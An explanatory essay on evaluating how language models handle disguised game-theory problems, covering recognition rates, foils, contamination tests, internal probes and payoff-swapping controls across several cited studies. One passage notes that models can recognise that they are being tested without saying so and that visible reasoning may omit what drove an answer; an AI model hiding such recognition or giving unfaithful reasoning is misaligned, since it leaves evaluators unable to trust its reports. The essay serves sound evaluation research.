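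Newer models still respond to the tone of an instruction, though to different degrees. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models produced strategies under aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions. When two aggressive strategies played each other, those from Claude 4.6 never cooperated, those from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated less than 1 percent of the time, and those from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 41 percent of the time. With neutral instructions, the rates were 100, 88 and nearly 100 percent, respectively. A story about ruthless competitors might therefore affect some of these models more than others.

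### A bare task or a story

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by dropping the story. Ong (2026) tested how much this helps in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*. One version of the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma and used prisoners, years in prison and the actions Cooperate and Defect. Another replaced the name with "a game" and kept everything else. A neutral version described a competition between players who chose X or Y and lost dollars.

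Ong ran each version with standard payoffs and with flipped ones, which kept the game the same but swapped which action led to which outcome. With flipped payoffs, two players who both chose Defect served one year each, and two who both chose Cooperate served three. The number of rounds was unstated, so opening with the cooperative move was reasonable. A model that did so and followed the payoffs would pick Defect in none of the standard runs and all of the flipped ones.

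The table shows how often each model picked Defect, or Y in the neutral version, in the first round. The first figure is for standard payoffs and the second for flipped payoffs, each based on 20 runs.

| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, direct answer | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Name removed | 0%, 35% | 0%, 70% | 10%, 15% | 0%, 0% |
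| Neutral | 5%, 100% | 25%, 70% | 11%, 75% | 0%, 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model ever responded to the flip. Both wrote that tit for tat was a good strategy and that it begins by cooperating, then picked the action called Cooperate. With the name removed, GPT-4o still identified the prisoner's dilemma in its reasoning. It correctly reported the new prison sentences for matching choices, but when the choices differed it gave the standard game's outcome, writing that a lone defector would go free. In the neutral version, both models mostly followed the payoffs.

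This is strong evidence that familiar wording can override the payoffs in a prompt, at least for these two older models. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the setting, because the neutral version changed the action names, the prison story and the unit at once. The new action names might account for most of the improvement. "Competition" isn't entirely neutral either, since it suggests that the players are rivals.

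Ong also suggests that reasoning may strengthen a model's assumptions, because in the version without the name, GPT-4o adapted in 7 of 20 runs when it reasoned first and 14 of 20 when it didn't. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 percent of the time. In the neutral version, GPT-4o adapted more often when it reasoned first, doing so in every run. Whether reasoning helps or hurts may depend on whether the wording leads the model to a remembered answer. Ong didn't test any models trained to reason at length.

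Ong recommends symbolic, neutral descriptions wherever possible. These are easier to audit, but a bare task can still be recognisable. A task with two players, two options and four payoffs looks like a game theory exercise, and a model has probably seen many of those. In the neutral version with flipped payoffs, GPT-4o described choosing Y as testing cooperation. Ong treats this as a trace of the old assumptions, but the model could also have worked out from the payoffs alone that Y was the cooperative action.

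A bare task is better for testing whether a model can follow payoffs, but a story may be better for predicting what it will do when a user asks for advice about a business partner or a neighbour. In a summary of *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Heydari and Lorè argue that a plausible situation can be relevant to judging a model's alignment, even if it disrupts the model's strategic reasoning. On this view, the setting's effect is part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

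Using both the story and the bare task gives the evaluator more information, provided the two versions state the same facts. If the farm story rules out further dealings, the bare task must do so too. Suppose a model then cooperates in 80 percent of runs on the story and 40 percent on the bare task. The story may have evoked a norm of sharing, or the model may have recognized the bare task and given the textbook answer. A second story with the opposite associations, such as two rival traders at an auction, can help separate these explanations. If the model cooperates much less in the auction story than in the farm story, the sharing norm is the more likely cause. If it cooperates in about 80 percent of runs on both stories, recognition of the bare task becomes more plausible, although something else the stories share could also explain the result.

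### Why one setting is not enough

With 300 runs, an evaluator can measure a model's cooperation rate in one setting with a standard error of less than 3 percentage points. But more runs of the farm story can't show what the model would do if the players were clinics sharing a scanner or ships sharing a berth.

Suppose a model cooperates 50 percent of the time on average across all suitable settings, and that its rate varies between settings with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the evaluator draws k settings at random and runs each one n times, the standard error of the estimated average is

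√(0.04/k + 0.21/(kn)).

Here 0.04 is the variance between settings, and 0.21 is the average variance of a single run within a setting. Three hundred runs can then give very different levels of precision:

| Settings | Runs per setting | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 20.2 points |
| 10 | 30 | 6.9 points |
| 30 | 10 | 4.5 points |

Testing a problem in more settings is much more useful than repeating it in the same one, especially at low temperatures. Pal and colleagues chose parameters that make the models' outputs fairly predictable, so 50 identical answers show mainly that the model is consistent on that exact prompt.

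The calculation assumes that the settings are a random sample from a larger group, which the evaluator has to define. For the prisoner's dilemma, it might be "two organisations that share a limited resource, choose once at the same time and will not deal with each other again". The evaluator can write 60 settings that fit this description, audit them all, and draw 30 at random before seeing any results. Publishing the full list, including the rejected settings and the reasons for rejecting them, lets others check that the evaluator didn't pick settings for their striking results. The result then applies to situations that fit the description, but not to dilemmas between friends or family members.

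Few studies have come close to this. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 fifteen role descriptions, such as a ruthless trader or a community organiser. According to Pal and colleagues, Phelps and Russell paired each role with 30 random combinations of details, including the names of the actions and the pronoun for the partner, which made 450 simulated participants. But every participant was in the same investment banking story, so the results average over many wordings but come from a single setting.

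The rate for each setting is worth publishing along with the average, as is the rate for each option order. Evaluators comparing several models should also give them all the same settings, since one model could otherwise look more cooperative only because it was given friendlier stories.

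## Testing whether the model still recognises the problem

A model may recognise a problem from its structure alone, even after an evaluator has changed the action names, option order, payoffs and setting. The recognition rate is the share of runs in which a model shows that it has identified the familiar problem. Evaluators can estimate it from the model's reasoning, from its answers to questions about the problem or, if they have access to the model's weights, from its internal activity. Each method can miss recognition or report it where there was none.

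### Counting names in reasoning traces

The simplest test is to count how many of the reasoning traces the model has already produced name the problem. A search for "prisoner's dilemma" would miss a trace that mentions only "the game with the two suspects", so it helps to have a second model read the traces. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), OpenAI's o3 judged whether each trace compared the game with another one, and two of the researchers checked several traces by hand.

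The judge needs a precise question because a trace can mention the prisoner's dilemma without concluding that the problem is one, as in "this resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs are different". A model may also name the wrong game, as GPT-4 did when it called a stag hunt a prisoner's dilemma. The evaluator can measure such errors by repeating the count on problems that are not prisoner's dilemmas.

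This count is a lower bound, because a model can recognise the problem without writing that it does. Researchers who study whether models notice that they are being tested face the same difficulty, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines a kind of recognition that the model does not put into words. Visible reasoning may also omit or distort information that influenced the answer, according to *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026). Summaries of reasoning traces can also leave out a passing mention of the problem.

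This method doesn't work when a model answers in one word. The evaluator could ask for reasoning in separate runs, but reasoning can change the model's choice, as it did for Llama-3-70B, so the rate from those runs may not apply to the one-word answers.

### Nine models and two disguised games

Rada and Lisý ran the most detailed test of this kind, using tic-tac-toe and four disguised versions of it. The first kept the board and rules but removed the name and replaced X and O with B and W. In the second, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and a player wins by holding three that add up to 15. The third added 5 to every number. The fourth turned the second into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide, with the numbers as jump lengths.

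Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent and moved first in half of them. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if a perfect player could have made it, and left out positions where every legal move was optimal. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of trace summaries that named tic-tac-toe, and the second is the percentage of optimal moves. The figures are rounded, so there can be occasional exceptions even where the table shows 100.

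| Model | Ordinary game (optimal only) | New markers | Numbers summing to 15 | Numbers summing to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88 | 83, 87 | 93, 89 | 42, 79 | 48, 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96 | 100, 95 | 92, 99 | 26, 99 | 19, 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90 | 94, 89 | 95, 90 | 54, 78 | 74, 84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 36, 92 | 59, 97 | 58, 97 | 86, 95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 99, 100 | 83, 100 | 41, 100 | 76, 100 |
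| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95 | 100, 96 | 100, 100 | 63, 99 | 44, 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 49, 97 | 58, 100 | 44, 100 | 71, 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 98, 100 | 99, 100 | 83, 100 | 98, 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96 | 42, 98 | 91, 100 | 28, 94 | 76, 96 |

Counting the summaries that name the game can miss many cases where a model recognised it. In the column for new markers, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named tic-tac-toe in fewer than half of their summaries, although the board was the same and three in a row still won. These models probably recognised the game but often played it without mentioning its name.

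GPT-5 mini named the game more often in the river story (86 percent) than with new markers (36 percent), perhaps because it had to translate the story into something easier to play. A more elaborate disguise can therefore raise the naming rate even if it makes the game harder to recognise, so ranking disguises or models by naming rate alone is risky.

Gemini 3.1 Pro named the game in 83 to 99 percent of its summaries, depending on the version, and made no mistakes in any version. It may have remembered good moves or worked them out, but the results don't show which, because either would produce perfect play.

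Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's near-perfect play when the numbers had to sum to 30 is more informative. The published confidence interval implies about two mistakes in a little over 200 counted moves, so the good moves can't all have come from the quarter of traces that named the game.

The naming rate doesn't show how the model chose its moves. The model may still have relied on memory, either by recognising tic-tac-toe without naming it or by remembering the puzzle about numbers that sum to 15 and subtracting 5 from each number. It could also have played from the rules, by checking whether any free number would complete a winning sum for itself or its opponent.

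Rada and Lisý use the result to argue against a narrower explanation, that the models make mistakes because they remember tic-tac-toe positions imperfectly. If that were so, mistakes should become more common when the models stop recognising the game, but Flash Lite's did not. This is good evidence that faulty recall wasn't the main cause of Flash Lite's mistakes, though recall may still have helped with its good moves.

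The river story fits their argument less well. Flash Lite's naming rate fell to 19 percent and its share of optimal moves to 70 percent, and Qwen 3.5 also did much worse. The models may have done worse because they no longer recognised the game, or because interpreting the story took extra work. Flash Lite wrote about 2,200 tokens per move in the ordinary game, 5,800 when the numbers summed to 30 and 8,800 in the story. The extra text suggests extra work, but a model that had recognised the game would also need text to translate each position.

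An evaluator could learn more by comparing, within one version, the moves where the trace named the game with the moves where it didn't. If the moves were much better when the trace named the game, recognition would be a more plausible explanation for good play. The two groups would need to contain similar positions, because a model might name the game more often when the position is easy.

Rada and Lisý also tested Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles. In their version, the piles start with 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, and whoever takes the last stone loses. In one disguised version, the piles become light bulbs that players dim. In another, players add stones until the piles reach fixed sizes, and in a third, they move four characters across a grid to escape a danger.

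Nim can be solved with a short calculation. A player writes the pile sizes in binary and combines them into a single number, called the Nim-sum. Except near the end, a player who faces a Nim-sum of zero will lose against perfect play. A model that recognises Nim can therefore recall this method instead of a particular move, but it still has to apply the method to the current piles, which takes reasoning as well as memory.

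In the version with added stones, the nine models named Nim in 71 to 99 percent of their summaries. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 had the lowest rates, 76 and 71 percent, but played 100 and 99 percent of their moves optimally. GPT-OSS 120B named Nim in 96 percent of its summaries, but its share of optimal moves fell from 98 percent in the ordinary game to 92 percent, so a model can evidently identify a game and still sometimes apply the strategy incorrectly.

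### Recognition from structure alone

The number game and Nim are old puzzles, so a model's training data may include something close to the disguised versions. Newly written stories are a better test of whether the model can recognise a problem from its structure alone. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write stories based on the prisoner's dilemma without stating the payoff matrix, with 100 stories for each combination of topic, type of world and relationship between the characters. In one story, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms, and the outcomes are described in words, such as a short-term boost to one side's reputation.

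GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then chose between options A and B and justified their choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each justification mentioned the prisoner's dilemma or game theory, and the share that did ranged from 16.5 to 70.5 percent. These models could therefore often recognise at least the type of problem without familiar action names or numbers. GPT-4o also identified the game in the earlier case where Ong removed its name, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt still contained the words Cooperate and Defect.

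The shares are only a rough measure of recognition of the prisoner's dilemma. A mention of game theory is much less specific than the game's name, and one of the players also acted as the judge. The stories may also have contained a cue besides the incentives, because they ran through all four combinations of two people's choices, as game theory exercises typically do whatever the topic.

Robinson and Burden also found that the models' choices varied as much among stories the models had explicitly called a prisoner's dilemma as among the other stories, so recognising the dilemma did not determine the choice. A high recognition rate shows only that a remembered answer could have influenced the choice.

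An evaluator can't remove the problem's structure without changing the decision, so a recognition rate of zero is often unrealistic. Describing the outcomes less symmetrically, or spreading them through a longer story, may reduce recognition. But each added sentence can add facts, and a model that has trouble finding the payoffs may make a poor choice for that reason.

### Asking the model

A direct question can reveal recognition that the model didn't write down. After a run, the evaluator might ask, "Is this a version of a well-known problem, and if so, which one?" The answer will tend to overstate recognition, because the question prompts the model to look for a match it might not have looked for while choosing.

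Models can miss a strategic situation when nobody points it out. *KWBench* (2026) gives models ordinary workplace tasks that contain an unstated problem, such as a request from someone whose interests conflict with the user's. Only 25 to 38 percent of attempts at its game-theoretic tasks passed. *KWBench* attributes this to a failure of recognition, but a model could also have noticed the conflict and still done what the user asked. The paper proposes repeating the tasks with the strategic situation spelled out, which would help separate these explanations.

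The evaluator should use a new session to ask whether the model recognises the problem. Asking before the model chooses can change its choice, and if the question comes afterwards in the same session, the model may name whichever problem best fits what it has just done. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) avoids both difficulties by asking separately whether the model can name the experiment from its instructions. This shows whether the model can identify the problem, but not necessarily whether it did so while playing.

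#### Why the question needs foils

Suppose an evaluator asks a model about 100 disguised prisoner's dilemmas, and the model correctly names 60 of them. If it also gives that name to 50 percent of unrelated problems, called foils, it may just be offering the best-known answer. The hit rate, H, is the share of disguised problems that the model names correctly, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of foils to which it wrongly gives the same name.

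The simplest comparison is H − F, known as Youden's J, which is 10 percentage points here. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses Youden's J to set the threshold of a test for memorised problems.

The evaluator can also estimate the recognition rate r by assuming that the model always names a problem it recognises, and otherwise names the prisoner's dilemma as often as it does for foils. Then

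H = r + (1 − r)F, so r = (H − F)/(1 − F).

With H = 60 percent and F = 50 percent, r is only 20 percent. With the same hit rate and 5 percent false alarms, r is 58 percent. The assumption won't hold exactly, but the estimate shows how much the interpretation of a hit rate depends on the false-alarm rate.

With 100 disguised problems and 100 foils, even the 10-point difference could be due to chance, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24 points. With 400 of each, the interval runs from about 3 to 17 points.

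Foils should match the disguised problems in length, layout and style, or the model could tell them apart without considering the decision. The 48 random games that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos wrote with the actions Circle and Square would be a useful starting point, since they all follow one template. But six are social dilemmas, in which both players have a dominant action and would do better if neither used it. "Prisoner's dilemma" would be a reasonable label for any of these six, so an evaluator should leave them out.

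Games similar to the prisoner's dilemma, such as the stag hunt, are also worth including and reporting separately from the unrelated foils. A model that calls every stag hunt a prisoner's dilemma, but never does so with a route-planning problem, has recognised the type of game but not the specific game.

#### Offering a list

The question can also be multiple choice. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026), models had to match short records of play to one of several descriptions of games. An evaluator could do the same with descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony, plus "none of these". Without the last option, the model would have to choose a familiar game even if it recognised nothing.

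Asking the model to choose from a list of game descriptions makes its answers easy to score, but the model can match the payoffs to the right description even if it would never have thought of the prisoner's dilemma unaided. An open question is therefore better for estimating recognition, while a list is better for testing whether a model can tell the games apart.

### Putting the name back

Evaluators can also look for signs of recognition in the model's choices. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes a version that names the experiment in the prompt the model acts on. For a disguised prisoner's dilemma, the evaluator would add the sentence "This is a prisoner's dilemma" and change nothing else.

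If the model chooses differently after being told the game's name, this suggests that the disguise worked at least in part, because the name added something the model wasn't already using. An unchanged choice is harder to interpret, because the model may have already recognised the game, or may respond only to the payoffs whether or not it knows the name.

Any name might affect the model, so the test needs a control. The evaluator can add a sentence with an invented name, such as "This is a Harrow game", to another set of runs. If the invented name has the same effect as the real one, the effect probably comes from presenting the task as a named game.

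### Contamination tests

Contamination means a model has trained on the material later used to test it. One common check, a completion test, gives the model the beginning of an item and measures how closely it reproduces the rest. Another measures how predictable the item's wording is to the model, compared with similar text it is less likely to have seen. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses both, and its completion test shows models the first 60 percent of each question. It cautions that neither test rules out broader exposure to the subject.

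That limitation matters a great deal for familiar problems, because a model that has never seen the evaluator's prompt would fail to complete it but could still recognise the game.

He et al. showed how easily rewording defeats a completion test. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the test flagged 100 percent of contaminated maths problems in their original wording but only 16.7 percent after GPT-4o-mini had rephrased them. The first figure was guaranteed, because the researchers had selected problems that the model could complete exactly. The fall is still informative because the model had apparently memorised these problems. Almost any disguised version will pass a completion test, so passing is little evidence that the disguise works.

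*LogitTrace*, a more sophisticated test, tracks how early in the model's processing an answer takes shape. It flagged 63.1 percent of the rephrased problems and 2.2 percent of the clean ones. However, the clean problems came from newer competitions and other collections, so the detector could have learned differences between the sources. In a better-controlled experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on the target problems, and the share that the detector flagged rose from 2.2 to as much as 45.1 percent. The detector seems to respond to exposure, but it missed more than half of the problems even when the model could reproduce 78.5 percent of them exactly.

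For disguised decision problems, contamination tests are most useful for checking whether the model has become familiar with a published prompt itself. The two-player game in which players choose between Option J and Option F is a good candidate for such a test. If a model can complete the prompt's wording, the evaluator should write a new one.

### Readings from inside a model

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion after each earlier layer, which shows which token the model would most likely write next if it stopped at that layer.

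Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They compared only the two action words, so the words' probabilities always added up to 100 percent. Their main results average over 50 prompts with invented histories of 5 to 24 rounds, in which both players had repeatedly defected.

When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the model gave Defect the higher probability through layer 23. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95 percent at layer 30 and dropped to 39 percent after the last layer. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers removed the stated equilibrium, the game's name and the standard payoffs. When they called the actions Circle and Square, the late rise disappeared. The probability of the cooperative action peaked at 99 percent at layer 8 and fell to 15 percent by the end.

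The lens compares two possible actions, so it can show which action the model favours but not which game the model has identified. Removing the game's name, before the action words were changed, took Llama-3-8B from nearly always defecting to often cooperating, while the lens reading stayed almost the same. The reading therefore did not capture the name's effect on the choice, and it is not good evidence that the model recognised the prisoner's dilemma until the action words changed.

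Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured choices in the model's normal chat format and asked for one word. For the lens, they used plain text with an invented history and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The readings also predict behaviour less well than the study claims. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that the final readings rank three models in the same order as how often the models cooperated when reasoning step by step. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperation, 82 percent, but their table shows that it defected almost every time when reasoning step by step. The study seems to have misread a distance of zero from equilibrium as full cooperation, when it means mutual defection.

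The order of the labels can also affect internal readings. The researchers took readings for six of their random games, all with the actions Circle and Square. The shape of the curve depended on which label came first, not on the structure of the game or the model's choices. With Circle first, the curve peaked early and then declined, as it had in the disguised prisoner's dilemma. With Square first, it rose late and stayed high. An evaluator who used only one order could mistake an effect of the labels for an effect of the disguise, so internal readings need counterbalancing as much as choices do.

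Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the probability of Cooperate rose even more strongly in the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and didn't fall back at the end. The word's strong effect therefore seems to come from general training text, not from later training to be helpful. However, these readings came from an earlier, less controlled procedure, and they don't show whether the model learned the association from the word's ordinary meaning or from writing about the prisoner's dilemma.

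#### Looking for the problem's name

A more direct method would be to check the model's internal state for words that identify the problem. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses a related tool, the Jacobian lens, to score chosen words from that state before the model writes anything. An evaluator could track "prisoner" or "dilemma" while the model reads a disguised version. The tool can only score words that are single tokens, so it can't score the full name, "prisoner's dilemma". "Dilemma" alone might also score highly for any difficult choice.

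Foils, or plausible wrong answers, can also help test whether a model recognises a problem. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test that presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method uses a model's internal activity to identify which of several answers the model recognises as correct, even when it has been told to give a wrong one. Across eight models, the method found the right answer 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions the models did not know, it still did so 28 to 40 percent of the time, so using the 25 percent expected from guessing as a baseline would overstate what the models recognised.

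Dingeto's method reads which answer a model considers correct, so it would need new testing before anyone used it to find out which problem a model has recognised. An evaluator could replace the answers with the names of familiar problems, but those names would then appear in the prompt and could lead the model to recognise the problem, just as a direct question does.

#### Training a probe

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to distinguish familiar problems from new ones. *Reason to Rote* (2025) points out that a linear probe can memorise patterns in its training data, whereas the logit lens, which doesn't learn from examples, detects only information already present.

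A probe will use any difference between the two sets of problems. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, cites work by Das and colleagues in which a classifier distinguished a model's training material from newer material without using the model. It could do this because the two sets came from different periods and differed in topic and style. Braun therefore requires that, if the model had seen neither set, a reader could not distinguish them by the text alone.

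With stricter controls, Braun's own probe found no contamination in any model, including some that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. One result looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction. The study leaves open whether models have a general internal signal of familiarity.

Disguised games add another difficulty, because the two sets have to differ in structure. If one set contains prisoner's dilemmas and the other contains different games in the same template, a probe could succeed by detecting that T > R > P > S. The model might represent this ordering just from comparing the payoffs. The probe's success would then show that the model had understood the game, but not that it had connected the game with anything it had read.

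Even a probe that detected recognition wouldn't show that the model had used it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) distinguishes between what an observer can read from a model's internal state and what the model's answer expresses, which can differ. These internal methods also require access to the model's activity, which developers of the leading commercial models rarely give to outsiders.

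### Combining the tests

Combining reasoning traces with questions is the practical choice for most evaluators. They can first run the disguised problem and record the model's choices and any reasoning. They can then ask the model, in new sessions, whether it recognises a familiar problem in the same prompts and in a set of foils. A judge that doesn't know which problems are foils can score the traces and answers.

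Suppose 25 percent of the traces name the prisoner's dilemma, the model identifies it in 70 percent of cases when asked, and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent. The formula above then gives a corrected rate of 67 percent. The recognition rate during the original runs was probably between 25 and 67 percent, because models often recognise the problem without naming it in the trace, and asking about it tends to prompt recognition. Publishing only one of these figures would make the disguise look much better or worse than the evidence supports.

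These rates apply to one model and one version of the prompt. The evaluator should measure them again after changing either, and should use many different foils instead of repeating a few. If both rates stay high after several attempts to improve the disguise, the model is probably recognising the problem's structure. The evaluator will then learn more by changing the payoffs so that the standard answer becomes wrong.

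## Testing whether choices follow the payoffs

An evaluator can test whether a model relied on a remembered answer by changing the payoffs so that a different choice becomes right, then checking whether the model's choice changes too.

The full test uses four versions of a problem, each combining a familiar or new surface with the original or changed payoffs. For example, in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, the evaluator can swap T with R and P with S. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 5 and defecting earns 3, while against a defector, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0. Cooperation now dominates, so the game becomes Harmony. The prompt still contains the words Cooperate and Defect and the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0, which makes this version a payoff-changing control.

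The table shows how often four imaginary models would cooperate if the evaluator prompted them to maximise their own points and counterbalanced the action names and option order.

| How the model chooses | Familiar surface, original payoffs | New surface, original payoffs | Familiar surface, changed payoffs | New surface, changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the payoffs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
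| Recalls "defect" if it sees the usual words, otherwise compares the payoffs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Picks the action called Cooperate, otherwise tosses a coin | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that compares the payoffs and one that recalls the textbook answer both defect in the original problem and in the disguised version. Their choices differ only when the payoffs change but the usual wording stays. A model that always picks the first option is also stable when the surface changes, because it ignores the game. Stability is therefore good evidence only if the model also responds to the payoffs.

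Ong's experiment with flipped payoffs included all four versions. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its opening choices looked stable across surfaces under the standard payoffs. Only the flipped payoffs showed that its choices did not follow the payoffs when the prompt named the game.

A useful control is a game in which the model's usual choice is wrong. A model that already cooperates throughout a long prisoner's dilemma should also cooperate in Harmony, so Harmony would not show whether it follows the payoffs. For this model, the evaluator can swap R and P, which gives T = 5, P = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. Defection still dominates, but mutual defection now gives each player 3 and mutual cooperation only 1, so there is no reason to cooperate even in a long game. A model that still cooperates is probably responding to the action's name.

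### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Georgousis and colleagues ran all four versions on six models from 2024 and 2025, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. None of the six is among the leading models now. Each game lasted 16 rounds, though the printed prompt does not state the number of rounds. The original payoffs were T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. Swapping the values of T and R turned the game into a stag hunt. The new action names were Stag for Cooperate and Hare for Defect.

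With the stag-hunt payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the other player's probability of cooperating is above one-third. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 3.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

The captions on two sets of published results appear to be swapped. Under the caption for new names with the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, models that cooperated in every round scored 96 points, or 6 per round, which is possible only with the stag-hunt payoffs. Under the caption for new names and new payoffs, full cooperation earned 64 points, or 4 per round, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores against a program that plays the one-shot equilibrium also suggest a swap. This program always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so no model can score more than 32 against it, but most scores under the names-only caption were around 40 or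 higher.

The table below sorts the results by the payoffs that the scores imply. It shows how often each model cooperated with another copy of itself, averaged over nine pairings of prompt styles with five games each. The published rates have only one decimal place, so the averages are approximate.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, usual names | Prisoner's dilemma, stag-hunt names | Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma names | Stag hunt, usual names |
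|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 18% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 12% | 7% | 67% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7% | 8% | 17% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 86% | 57% | 69% | 93% |

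Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 cooperated almost always in the prisoner's dilemma, and continuing to do so in the stag hunt would have earned them the same top scores they got there. Georgousis and colleagues take those scores as a sign that the models adapted to the new incentives. But cooperation was reasonable in both games, so the change of payoffs did not test whether these models adapt.

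Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning comes closest to the pattern expected of a model that follows the payoffs. Its cooperation rate rose by 55 points with one set of names and 65 with the other, and the names made little difference. The study describes it as unstable because it often missed the top score, but on this test its choices are better evidence of responding to the payoffs than those of the models that always cooperated.

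Mistral Large cooperated most when the action names appeared with their usual payoffs. When the actions were named Cooperate and Defect, it cooperated less after the payoffs changed to favour cooperation. This is consistent with the model relying partly on familiar combinations of names and payoffs, but it could also be chance.

Claude 3.5 and 3.7, which always cooperated with their own copies, cooperated in about 10 percent of rounds against the program that always defected, whichever names the actions had. They evidently responded to the other player's moves, which is different from responding to a change in the payoff matrix.

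The apparent mix-up also affects the study's conclusion that new names slow a model's adaptation to simple programs. With the captions corrected, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 needed only about two rounds to adapt to the equilibrium program under either set of names. The long delays, often until round 14 or later, occurred with the stag-hunt payoffs. With those payoffs, the program seems to have cooperated at random a third of the time, so the models had no fixed pattern to learn.

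Five games per pairing is very few. In one stag-hunt pairing, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 72 points with a standard deviation of 33, so the standard error is about 15 points. The averages in the table are steadier, but a difference as small as 12 versus 7 percent means little.

### Rock-paper-scissors with uneven stakes

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, and a model has almost certainly read this. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs so that this is no longer an equilibrium. In their version, paper wins 3 points from rock, while every other win is still worth 1.

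The new equilibrium takes only a few lines to find. Suppose the other player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The expected payoffs are then:

- Rock: s − 3p
- Paper: 3r − s
- Scissors: p − r

In an equilibrium that uses all three actions, each action must have the same expected payoff against the other player's mix, or a player would gain by dropping the worse ones. The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so this common payoff is zero. Setting each action's expected payoff to zero gives s = 3p, s = 3r and p = r. Since the probabilities add up to 1, 5r = 1, so the equilibrium is rock 1/5, paper 1/5 and scissors 3/5.

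Scissors becomes the most common action even though its own payoffs haven't changed, because the larger win makes paper more tempting and scissors beats paper. A model that keeps playing each action a third of the time is probably recalling the usual advice. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses an average of 2/3 of a point per round, or 16 points over the experiment's 24 rounds.

Georgousis and colleagues treat a shift towards the higher-reward actions as a sign that a model has adapted. But a model that read the matrix and simply favoured the larger reward would play more paper, which is the wrong response to the payoffs. The evaluator needs the shares of all three actions to distinguish this mistake from recall and from equilibrium play. Over 24 rounds, a model playing each action equally often would choose scissors about 8 times, and one playing the equilibrium would choose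 it about 14 times.

Total points are much less informative, because any two players with the same strategy average zero in this game. According to the study, many models scored close to zero because they chose each action about a third of the time, but two players who both played the equilibrium would also average zero.

In another version, Georgousis and colleagues reversed the winning relations, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. All wins were worth 1 point, so the equilibrium was still to play each action a third of the time, and even play couldn't show whether a model was following the new rules. This version is useful against a predictable opponent, because if the opponent always plays rock, the right reply is now scissors, and the remembered reply, paper, loses every time.

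With the relations reversed, Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 played about as well as before. Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 became less consistent and slower to adapt. The uneven stakes disrupted play more than the reversal did, and combining the two disrupted it most. These comparisons also rest on five games per pairing, or two where the model chose each move by majority vote among several of its answers.

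### Games with no textbook answer

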